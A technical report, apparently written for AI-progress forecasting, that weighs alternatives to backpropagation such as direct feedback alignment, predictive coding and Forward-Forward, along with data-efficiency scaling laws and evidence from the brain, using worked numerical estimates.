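Other rules give each layer a goal of its own. In Geoffrey Hinton's *Forward-Forward* algorithm, a layer learns to produce a high "goodness" G, such as the sum of its squared activities, for real examples x⁺ and a low one for false examples x⁻. A false example might be an image with the wrong label. The layer's loss is

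−log σ(G(x⁺) − θ) − log σ(θ − G(x⁻)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and θ is a threshold. A related approach, local cross-entropy, attaches a small classifier to each layer and trains the layer to predict the final answer directly. In *NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025), each block of the network learns separately to clean up a noisy version of the correct label.

| Rule | What a layer learns from | Does it approximate the gradient? |
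|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Error from the layer above, through random weights | Roughly, if the weights align |
| Direct feedback alignment | Output error, through random weights | Roughly, if the weights align |
| Target propagation | A target for its own activity | Not in its basic form |
| Predictive coding | Mismatches with its neighbours after settling | Closely, in networks much wider than they are deep |
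| Equilibrium propagation | The difference between two settled states | Yes, with a small enough nudge |
| Forward-Forward, local cross-entropy | Its own local loss | No |
| NoProp | A noisy label to clean up | No |

### A scaling law for direct feedback alignment

The most informative test so far is the 2022 study by Filipovich and colleagues. Earlier papers had mostly compared individual models, which makes it hard to tell whether a cheaper but less accurate method is worth using. Filipovich and colleagues compared scaling laws instead, and they set out four possible results in advance:

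- DFA is better at every compute budget.
- DFA is worse at small budgets but better at large ones.
- DFA is better at small budgets but worse at large ones.
- Backpropagation is better at every budget.

The study trained GPT-style transformers with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of English web text. These were the largest models anyone had trained with DFA. The training settings were tuned separately for each method. As a control, the study also trained models in which only the top layer learned, to check whether DFA was teaching the lower layers anything.

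They made several changes to help DFA work with transformers. They used backpropagation inside each block and took the error from just before the model's last step, which converts its internal state into word probabilities. Taking the error there shrank the error signal from 51,200 numbers to at most 1,408 and slightly improved the loss. They also left out the shortcut connections around each block when sending the learning signal, and replaced the slope of the ReLU function with that of a smoother function.

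The outcome was the fourth one. DFA did clearly better than the control, so the lower layers were learning, but at no budget was it the better choice. The fitted scaling exponents were 0.071 for backpropagation, 0.040 for DFA and 0.019 for the control. (Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.05 for backpropagation in a different setup, so exponents are best compared within a single study.)

To cut the loss by 10%, a developer has to multiply compute by (1/0.9)^(1/α), which is 4.4 for backpropagation, 13.9 for DFA and about 256 for the control.

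The exponents also imply that DFA falls further behind as compute grows. To match the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute with backpropagation, DFA needs an increase of 10^(0.071/0.040), or about 60 times, so its disadvantage grows about sixfold with every tenfold increase in backpropagation compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and the exponents hold, that disadvantage grows 3.5× a year. This extrapolation is very uncertain because today's largest models have far more than 509 million parameters, but the trend would have to change a great deal to favour DFA.

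Filipovich and colleagues counted compute in a way that favoured DFA. They left out the backpropagation inside each block, which put the total at 4ND operations instead of 6ND. They also tried 2ND, which counts only the forward pass. DFA still did worse than backpropagation at every compute budget. By the fitted exponents, the advantage from a threefold reduction like this disappears once the backpropagation budget has grown about fourfold.

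This result contradicted hopes raised in 2020, when Launay and colleagues applied DFA to a range of modern networks, including transformers, and concluded that it scaled to them. Julien Launay, who had championed the method, was also an author of the 2022 study.

The study covers only one local rule, one type of network and roughly a tenfold range of model sizes. The team didn't fully explore learning-rate schedules, but they thought the gap was too large for better schedules to close.

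### Can better feedback close the gap?

Since 2022, researchers have improved DFA mainly by replacing its fixed random matrices with feedback that adapts during training. The fixed matrices are a particular problem in convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small filter across an entire image, which gives their weights a repeating structure that a random matrix can't match. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* (Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 16-layer network VGG-16, trained with DFA to sort images into 100 classes, scored 1%, the same as guessing, compared with 70.3% when trained with backpropagation.

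Caillon and colleagues' method, GrAPE, combines DFA with forward-mode differentiation. During the forward pass, it measures how the output responds when a layer's activity changes in a random direction. It then turns the layer's feedback matrix slightly towards this estimate and applies the usual DFA update. Caillon and colleagues prove that the estimate points in the right direction on average, but the guarantee weakens as layers get wider. For a layer with 4,096 units, the guaranteed average cosine similarity is at most about 0.012, where 1 is perfect alignment. This is a milder form of the noise problem that limits gradient estimators.

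To correct the remaining errors, GrAPE can also occasionally run ordinary backpropagation on a single batch of data. On one image task, doing this once per epoch (one pass through the data) raised the accuracy of the 20-layer network ResNet-20 from 24.3% to 64.8%, compared with 68.7% when using backpropagation throughout. This required about 0.5% of the backward passes in normal training. The same step raised accuracy with plain DFA from 20.9% to 59.8%.

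*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness of the fixed matrix, which is that it stays the same for every input. In backpropagation, the signal a layer receives depends on how the layers above respond to the current input. The paper's method, NDFA, attaches a small two-layer network to each section of the main network and trains it to predict the correct label. The slopes of this small network then replace the fixed matrix.

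*Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), a June paper from the Tokyo laboratory Sakana AI, drops the matrix. Its version of a rule called *error diffusion* assigns each hidden unit to one output, in rotation, so with ten classes every tenth unit learns from the error for the same class. It also requires each unit to be purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, as most neurons seem to be. This takes about 32 million parameters, compared with about 8 million for DFA.

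| Method | Network and task | Backpropagation | DFA | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrAPE | Transformer-Base, text from Wikipedia (perplexity, lower is better) | 29.8 | 52.0 | 42.3, or 33.1 with one backpropagation batch per epoch |
| NDFA | ViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 73.6% | 0.7% | 66.3% |
| NDFA | ResNet-32, ImageNet | 69.2% | 44.2% | 61.3% |
| Error diffusion | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 images | Not tested | 69.1% | 61.7% |

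All of these networks are small. ViT-Tiny has about 6 million parameters. Transformer-Base had 65 million in the original 2017 transformer paper, where it was the smaller of two sizes.

GrAPE is the only one of the three that its developers tested on language. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. GrAPE with occasional backpropagation reached a perplexity of 33.1, which corresponds to a loss about 3% higher than backpropagation's 29.8. Using the exponent that Filipovich and colleagues found for backpropagation, that gap is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 8 or 9 for DFA's perplexity of 52.0. These conversions are very rough because the model was trained on 20 passes through a small dataset, but they suggest that GrAPE with occasional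 backpropagation is a substantial improvement over DFA.

It is less clear whether GrAPE could save time. It was 6 to 20% slower per step than backpropagation in the main experiments, which ran the layers one after another. A small prototype that ran them in parallel was about three times faster, but that model was only 128 units wide and would leave most of a modern chip idle. In large training runs, GrAPE would at best double the speed, which would save only about three months, and it would lose much of this to its lower accuracy. It still uses backpropagation inside the attention layers.

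NDFA's results also depend on some backpropagation. For the ImageNet tests, Lin and colleagues divided each network into three sections and used backpropagation within each. When they split a ResNet-32 into 16 sections instead of 4, its accuracy on a 100-class task fell from 55.4% to 50.5%. Backpropagation through the whole network reached 68.0%.

Yamada and colleagues compared error diffusion with backpropagation on reinforcement learning tasks, with mixed results. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, error diffusion scored 5,494 and backpropagation 3,520. The two were about equal on Ant, another locomotion task. On Craftax, a more open-ended game of exploration and survival, backpropagation scored 27.0 and error diffusion 20.9. Local rules may be good enough for small control problems, but Craftax is probably closer to the tasks that forecasts of AI progress are about.

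### Predictive coding in deep networks

Until recently, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation matched backpropagation only in networks of about five to seven layers. Qi and colleagues traced the problem in predictive coding to the settling phase. Nearly all the energy stays close to the output, and the early layers receive orders of magnitude less, so they have almost nothing to learn from. The team temporarily counted each layer's mismatch more heavily when the signal first reached that layer, and based part of the weight update on the activities from before settling. With these changes, predictive coding came close to backpropagation on convolutional networks of up to 15 layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

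In *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, Innocenti (2025) trained much deeper networks, with more than 100 layers, and reached competitive accuracy on simple classification tasks. His method, μPC, rescales the weights and activities so that signals neither explode nor vanish as the network grows. He describes ImageNet and language models as unsolved challenges, and thinks local rules may prove practical only on analog or brain-like chips.

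The 2026 theory by Innocenti and colleagues explains when predictive coding should work at scale. In the worked example, the update to the first layer was too small by a factor of 11, which is 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. With suitable scaling, this factor approaches 1 as the network gets wider, and the predictive coding gradient approaches the one from backpropagation. The relative difference between the two gradients is proportional to L/N, the network's depth divided by its width. Large language models are much wider than they are deep. For example, L/N is below 0.01 for a model with 64 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide.

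They proved this for linear networks and then checked it on more realistic ones, including 12-block transformers trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. The two gradients pointed in almost the same direction as long as the activities had settled. But the team trained every model for only 100 steps, partly because settling took up to 100,000 iterations in the deepest networks, so it is still unknown whether predictive coding can train a transformer to completion.

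Settling could use far more compute even with fewer iterations. Innocenti and colleagues cite an estimate that predictive coding takes about as long as backpropagation when the number of iterations equals the number of layers. All the layers work at once, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Each iteration takes about four operations per parameter per token, two to compute the predictions and two to pass the mismatches down. With 64 iterations and a weight update, a 64-layer model would need about 258ND operations, 43 times as many as backpropagation. If effective compute grows 15× a year, it would take about 17 months to make up that difference.

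As with EGGROLL, a learning rule whose updates converge to the gradient has little room to learn more from each token than backpropagation does. Earlier work found that predictive coding could learn faster in some very deep, narrow networks, but Innocenti and colleagues show that this advantage depends on a setup that becomes unstable as the network grows.

### Giving each layer its own goal

Evidence from language modeling suggests that rules that don't approximate the gradient do worse than backpropagation, though in principle they could do better. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared backpropagation with Forward-Forward and local cross-entropy by training transformers of five sizes on web text, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

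| Parameters | Backpropagation | Local cross-entropy | Forward-Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 68 | 84 | 313 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-Forward's perplexity was 3.7 times backpropagation's in the smallest model and 9.2 times in the largest, and it stopped improving beyond 51 million parameters. Local cross-entropy did much better, but its perplexity relative to backpropagation's also grew, from 1.2 times to 1.5 times.

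Wu and colleagues didn't fit scaling exponents, but we can estimate them roughly from their smallest and largest models. If we convert the perplexities to losses and assume that compute grows with parameters times tokens, the exponents are about 0.068 for backpropagation, 0.054 for local cross-entropy and 0.020 for Forward-Forward. A 10% cut in the loss would then take about 5, 7 and 170 times as much compute, respectively. The backpropagation exponent is close to the 0.071 that Filipovich and colleagues found, which is some evidence that the calculation is sensible.

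Wu and colleagues give two reasons for Forward-Forward's poor results. All the layers learn at the same time, so each layer has to adapt to inputs that keep changing as earlier layers update. The layers also tend to make different inputs look more and more alike. A layer can achieve a good local score while discarding distinctions that later layers need, and those layers send back no error signal to correct it. The experiments are more convincing than the proofs, which rely on strong assumptions, such as weights that stay close to their starting values.

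In the clearest experiment, researchers trained a 12-layer image network with the Forward-Forward objective and varied how far errors could travel. Accuracy was 53.0% when each layer learned alone, rose steadily as they grouped the layers into larger blocks, and reached 78.7% when errors could pass through all 12. Ordinary backpropagation, with its usual objective, reached 85.7%. Blocking the errors therefore accounts for about 26 of the 33 percentage points between Forward-Forward and backpropagation, and the different objective accounts for the other 7.

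Training in larger blocks may be more promising. Sakana AI's DiffusionBlocks method trains each block to move the representation a little closer to the answer, much as each step of a diffusion image generator removes some noise. Sakana AI's *diffusion blocks* reports results competitive with ordinary training on five architectures, including transformers that generate text. The Daily Pac's *sakana ai proposes diffusionblocks* (2026) lists accuracies on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image task, of 46.9% for DiffusionBlocks, 47.8% for backpropagation, and between 21.3% and 46.1% for versions of NoProp. The backpropagation baseline is weak, since the ResNet-20 that Caillon and colleagues trained with backpropagation scored 68.7% on the same dataset. The main benefit of DiffusionBlocks is lower memory use, because only one block has to be in training at a time, though training within a block still requires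 gradients.

### Is the comparison fair?

Defenders of local rules reply that backpropagation has had decades of tuning. Filipovich and colleagues accept this point and give it as their reason for undercounting DFA's compute. The advantage extends to architectures as well as training settings, because researchers kept the designs that worked well with backpropagation, including the transformer. Thirty years of designing networks for DFA might have produced quite different architectures. NDFA's jump from 0.7% to 66.3% on ViT-Tiny shows that large improvements are still possible.

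This reply explains the size of the gap at any one scale more convincingly than it explains the difference in exponents. Tuning usually shifts a scaling curve sideways without changing its slope, and the one large change of slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured came with a new architecture, the transformer. Local rules probably need a new architecture or a much better learning signal to catch up at scale, because further tuning is unlikely to be enough.

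The improved rules have mostly made progress by getting closer to the true gradient. Caillon et al. and Lin et al. both use similarity to that gradient as a measure of success, and predictive coding converges to the true gradient in wide networks. If this approach succeeds completely, the rules will learn about as well as backpropagation while letting layers update in parallel. That might be useful, but on ordinary chips it would move forecast dates by months at most.

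Nobody seems to have measured a scaling law on language for predictive coding, equilibrium propagation, target propagation or NoProp, or for newer versions of DFA such as GrAPE and NDFA, so one of them could still have a good exponent. GrAPE would be a natural candidate to test because it already trains a small language model fairly well. Repeating the 2022 experiment with GrAPE, on models from 57 million to 509 million parameters, would show whether better feedback improves the exponent or only narrows the gap with backpropagation at one size.

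## Would another algorithm need less data?

A new training method would move forecast dates by years only if it let models learn much more from each token. Researchers have already achieved gains of this kind on small language models, by an estimated factor of up to five, while still using backpropagation. They changed the regularization, the training objective or the number of models. The evidence so far suggests that the exact gradient isn't the main limit on *data efficiency*, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given performance.

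### How much text is left?

A forecast that extends the growth of compute usually assumes that data will grow too. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers get the most from their training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C / 6).

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore use about 58 trillion tokens to train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. If compute grows 5× a year, the demand for tokens grows √5×, or about 2.2×, a year. The supply of web text grows only 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

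*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) estimates that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024. They judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of this without hurting performance, and that repeating the good text would multiply the effective supply by three to five. Epoch AI's summary of the work, which has the same title, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, or about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

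The most recent update, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), is a little more pessimistic about text. It estimates that training datasets are growing 2.7× a year and says that public text could plausibly run out before 2027. But it also predicts that developers will have enough data of other kinds to keep scaling until 2030.

Reinforcement learning is one reason the stock of web text matters less, because this kind of training runs short of good problems instead. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the shortage of high-quality web text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques made up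 for it.

Synthetic text is another. For *It's All Training* (2026), the company Pleias and its academic partners turned about 80 million tokens of source text, mostly from Wikipedia, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and written-out reasoning. They then trained identical 600-million-parameter models on this and on two ordinary datasets, with equal compute. The model trained on synthetic data scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even though the other two models had extra training in how to answer questions. However, the models that wrote the synthetic text had learned from very large corpora, so the experiment doesn't show that such corpora are unnecessary.

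### What does repeating text cost?

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text several times. Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes, or epochs, so that D = RU. The Chinchilla scaling law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no model can remove and the other two terms are the costs of too few parameters and too little data. The formula treats a repeated token as if it were new. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with a smaller, "effective" amount of data:

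D̂ = U × [1 + r × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/r))].

The constant r sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The first few are worth almost as much as new text, and later ones add nothing.

In this formula an extra pass can never do harm, but in practice models eventually overfit: they memorize the training text and get worse on everything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this:

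L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U.

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so large models overfit sooner. This changes how a developer should divide compute between model size and epochs. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice under the Chinchilla law is a 700-million-parameter model trained for 10 epochs, which gave a perplexity of 20.4. Under a more flexible version of the new law, the best choice is 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which gave a lower perplexity of 17.7.

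Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost directly by comparing repeated text with the same amount of new text. For models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, the extra loss was about

0.0203 × [(R − 1) × N/U]^1.07 bits per byte.

At 20 training tokens per parameter, the penalty for repeating data was about 0.012 bits per byte after four epochs and about 0.29 after sixteen. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four to five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. None of these runs used *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and makes memorizing harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to a well-regularized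 model.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the same causes in a different way:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three parts of h stand for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. This law predicted the results of larger, unseen runs better than five rival laws in 16 of 18 tests. Its constants hold only for one architecture and one training recipe, including the optimizer. If a learning rule made better use of scarce data, refitting the law should therefore give a smaller overfitting term.

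*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a model is fine-tuned on long written-out reasoning, many passes over a small set of examples can work better than one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates.

### How far can backpropagation stretch a fixed dataset?

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They started with the standard recipe, tuning the number of epochs and the model size. The best loss they reached this way was 3.75, and beyond a certain point more epochs or more parameters made the model worse.

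They then tuned the weight decay as well, and the best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The standard recipe would have needed 2.29 times as much data to reach that loss.

The next gain came from *ensembles*, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With more and larger models, the estimated limit fell to 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach. This figure depends on several layers of extrapolation. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much data.

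| Recipe, 200 million tokens | Loss | Equivalent gain in data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× |
| Tuned weight decay, limit for large models | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles, joint limit | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The gains seem to last as datasets grow. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and all three recipes improved with data at nearly the same rate, which implies a roughly constant advantage. Large developers still use thousands of times more text than this. In a more practical test, they continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens did slightly better than a single model trained on all 73 billion.

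These methods use compute to save data. If each of the five 1.4-billion-parameter models makes 16 passes, as the tuning results suggest, the ensemble takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11,000 times as much as a compute-optimal single pass over the same text. EGGROLL makes a similar trade with its million copies. Any claim that an alternative to backpropagation saves data should be tested against a tuned ensemble, since every run by Kim and colleagues used backpropagation.

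### Does the gradient limit what a model learns?

An alternative that computes the same gradient as backpropagation would produce the same trained model, apart from rounding, so it couldn't improve data efficiency. Any limit on data efficiency must come from how training uses the gradient, or from the objective, architecture or regularization.

Chai and Xiong found that a second epoch was almost as good as new text, so a single small step along the gradient clearly doesn't extract everything from a batch. A method that learned as much in one pass as backpropagation does in four would save a lot of compute. It wouldn't save much data, though, because developers can already make four passes over the same data.

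After more passes over the training text, the main problem is overfitting, and a better gradient doesn't help with that. The gradient correctly shows how to lower the loss on that text, and memorizing it is one way to do so. A more powerful method of minimizing the same loss might memorize faster. Weight decay reduces overfitting because it works against the gradient.

A different learning rule could still plausibly do better. Many settings of the weights fit the training text about equally well, and the learning rule affects which one training finds. Kim and colleagues' most interesting evidence comes from distillation. Their best single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57. When they trained a new model of the same size on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight models, its loss was 3.36. The network could evidently hold a much better model than ordinary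 training had found, and finding it took no additional human text. A learning rule that found such a model directly, without first training an ensemble, would be valuable.

One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theory, is that a single training run tends to pick up only one of several useful patterns in the data, while separate runs pick up different ones. Evolution strategies might also help in principle, because with large enough noise they favour weights that still work well after random changes, which could act as regularization.

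But the distilled model and the ensemble that taught it both learned by backpropagation. The exact gradient was good enough once the model had better training data. In other cases too, apparent differences in data efficiency have come from something other than the gradient.

The clearest example involves diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Earlier studies had found that they learned more from limited data than ordinary language models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, which are about equal because the diffusion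 figure is an upper bound. Most of the supposed advantage therefore came from undertuning the ordinary model. Masking still helped somewhat, as adding a masked copy of each text to ordinary training worked about as well as having 1.3 times as much data.

This experiment varied the objective and the regularization, so it doesn't directly test the gradient method. But it shows how easily a researcher could credit a new learning rule with a gain that comes from regularization. A fair test would train the same transformer on the same 200 million tokens, change only the learning rule, and tune the weight decay separately for each rule.

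Architecture also affects how much data a model needs. A *looped* transformer runs the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters that could memorize the text. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with ten passes over 100 million tokens, looping matched the best loss of a well-tuned standard transformer with 2.2 times less compute. With plentiful data, making the network deeper during training improved the scaling exponent. Chen and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.8× at about 10²¹ FLOP and project 2.7× at 10²⁵. They trained these models by backpropagation too.

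Forethought expects that AI systems will eventually design a learning algorithm that needs far less data. It points out that learning algorithms often transfer well even when trained networks don't. For example, the algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, but a network trained on one would be bad at the other. This is a good reason to think an algorithm developed on computer-based tasks would work elsewhere, but it is little evidence about whether that algorithm would use backpropagation. Experiments so far suggest that a large gain is more likely to come from a new objective or architecture trained by backpropagation than from replacing backpropagation.

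### What would a tenfold gain do?

Suppose a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the data and still uses 6N operations per token. For the 2.9-trillion-parameter model above, the data needed falls from 58 trillion tokens to 5.8 trillion, and C = 6ND falls from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute multiplier is 10, which would save about ten months if effective compute grows 15× a year.

A developer would probably use the savings to train a bigger model. The model now learns as much from one token as it previously did from ten, so the best balance is 2 tokens per parameter instead of 20. With 10²⁷ FLOP, the developer would train a model with 9.1 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. At a fixed compute budget, the demand for text falls by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2.

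The date at which text runs out moves by the logarithm of this reduction divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in demand:

| Yearly growth in tokens used | Delay if the savings go into a bigger model | Delay if model sizes stay on the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2× (compute growing 5×) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 2.4× (Villalobos and colleagues) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.7× (Epoch AI) | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |

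So a median date of 2028 would move to 2029 or 2030, or to around 2031 at most. The delay is short for such a large improvement, but the models at the end of it would be much better. Based on figures from Villalobos and colleagues, text runs out when a training run reaches about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the new method would raise that to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The resulting model would match one that previously needed 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP and ten times the stock of text.

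In this case, data efficiency could be worth far more than ten months. If developers had no substitute for human text, more compute alone couldn't produce that model, and at 3% growth a year the web would take 78 years to supply ten times as much text. But synthetic data, reinforcement learning and ensembles are all partial substitutes, and the better they work, the closer the new method's value is to that of an ordinary compute multiplier.

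The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. A method that is ten times as data-efficient as the standard recipe is only 2.7 times as efficient as the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, and 1.9 times as efficient as their estimated limit. Unlike the ensemble, though, it wouldn't need thousands of times more compute.

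## Does the brain show that a better learning algorithm exists?

People learn from far less data than language models do, and their brains probably don't run backpropagation in its textbook form. The brain is good evidence that a learner can manage with much less data, but weak evidence that people need less because evolution found a better learning algorithm.

### The argument

Jacob Lagerros set out the argument in *Brains and backprop*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong. He wanted to know whether human-level AI needs entirely new learning algorithms (a "secret sauce") or only large improvements to existing algorithms and hardware. He proposed that a single discovery could settle this, namely whether the brain learns by gradient descent using backpropagation. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

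1. The brain learns better than deep learning does, from fewer examples and on about as much energy as a laptop uses.
2. If backpropagation were the best method that evolution could reach, the brain would use it.
3. So if the brain could have used backpropagation but doesn't, evolution found something better. Human-level AI has to wait until researchers find it too, and timelines are long.
4. If the brain does use backpropagation, evolution and researchers arrived at the same solution. The remaining work is mostly engineering, and timelines are shorter.

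The words "could have" in the third step matter. Lagerros distinguishes what is biologically *actual* (what the brain does), *plausible* (what evolution might have produced, under pressures such as saving energy) and *possible* (what a collection of cells could do at all). Wheels might be possible for an animal, but it is hard to see how they could evolve, so we can't infer much from the absence of wheeled animals about whether wheels are useful.

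| Backpropagation in the brain is | Lagerros's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Actual | Probably no secret sauce, shorter timelines |
| Plausible but not actual | Probably a secret sauce, longer timelines |
| Possible but not plausible | Unclear |
| Impossible | Unclear |

### Does the conclusion follow?

Steven Byrnes thinks we are in the bottom row. He argues that biological neurons can't run backpropagation, so the brain's use of something else is no evidence about which method is better. He was discussing the Forward-Forward algorithm, which he regards as a drop-in replacement for backpropagation because both adjust weights to fit known answers. He guesses that backpropagation already does this more or less optimally. A better replacement would make the loss fall faster during training but wouldn't give the system a new kind of ability. Byrnes thinks the important differences between brains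 and language models are in their overall design, such as how they plan and keep learning.

Even the second row is limited evidence about AI. The best method for a brain has to work with slow, noisy cells and little energy. A GPU has neither constraint, so evolution could have selected against backpropagation for reasons that don't apply to AI.

Several commenters on the post thought Lagerros had picked the wrong test. One argued that gradient descent is what matters, and that backpropagation is only an efficient way to compute the gradient. Computing a gradient amounts to solving a set of linear equations. In the worked example, the output error is −1, the first hidden error is 3 times the output error, and the second is −1 times the output error. Backpropagation solves these in order, starting from the output. A brain, which works in parallel, might instead adjust all the errors together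 until every equation holds. It would then be using gradient descent without backpropagation, and AI researchers would have no better learning rule to copy.

Others expected that several ideas were missing. One thought long-term memory might need changes to the architecture even if the brain uses backpropagation. Another argued that how a brain represents knowledge matters more than how it learns, because children seem to hear too little speech to work out grammar from nothing. If either is right, step 4 fails as well.

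A more optimistic commenter doubted that recent progress had needed big ideas. He guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could have come close to the state of the art in about three years.

### Could a brain run backpropagation?

The main obstacle is the *weight transport problem*. In the worked example, backpropagation found the hidden errors by multiplying the output error by the forward weights, 3 and −1. A computer can look these numbers up. In a brain, each weight is the strength of a synapse that carries signals one way, from the hidden neuron to the output neuron. The error would have to return through different synapses, which have no obvious way to copy those strengths.

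According to Lagerros, this problem led Geoffrey Hinton to give up for a decade on the idea that the brain uses backpropagation. He changed his mind in 2016, when work on feedback alignment showed that a network can learn with fixed random feedback. That method works poorly in deep networks, but researchers have since proposed more precise solutions.

*Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (Gierlich, Baumbach et al., 2026) uses the timing of the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send. If neuron A has a strong connection to neuron B, then B tends to fire soon after A. The synapse from B back to A has access to the same spikes, and their timing can carry information about the strength of the forward connection. The paper's learning rule strengthens a synapse when the receiving neuron fires first and weakens it when the sending neuron does, which gradually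 makes the two connections equally strong. The rule works in simulations, including deep networks that classify images.

Backpropagation also requires each neuron to handle both its activity and its error. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagation and the brain*, suggest that feedback nudges the neurons' activity and that the size of the change serves as the error signal. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026) is a first step towards testing whether synapses in the cortex learn from such changes.

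The brain could also use separate neurons to signal errors. In several species, some neurons respond to a mismatch between what an animal expects and what happens. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cortex with one population of neurons for errors and another for representations. The simulation's dynamics approximate backpropagation, and it can learn across many brain areas without separate forward and backward phases.

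These models show only that a brain could learn this way, and many neuroscientists still consider backpropagation in the brain implausible. But the models weaken Byrnes's claim that neurons can't implement it, at least if a close approximation counts.

### Error signals in the cortex

The best experimental evidence comes from mice. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang et al., 2025) tested whether individual neurons receive their own teaching signals. This is normally very hard to test because nobody knows how a given neuron affects behaviour, so the researchers chose the effects themselves. They connected two groups of four or five neurons to a display, so that activity in one group rotated a striped pattern towards a target and activity in the other rotated it away. The mouse received a reward when the pattern reached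 the target.

The team compared activity in each neuron's cell body with activity in its outer dendrites, the branches where feedback seems to arrive. When the error was falling, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. When the error was rising, the pattern reversed. Both patterns appeared in all six mice. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that suppress the dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn the task.

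*Nature* published the study in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led the team, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that it provided the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The finding counts against the idea that the cortex learns only from one reward signal broadcast to every cell, but it doesn't favor backpropagation over target propagation or direct feedback alignment, which also give each neuron its own signal. The recorded signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, so the experiment didn't test whether errors travel back through several layers. Francioni and colleagues can't yet say where the signals come from, or whether they change synapses or only affect activity in the moment.

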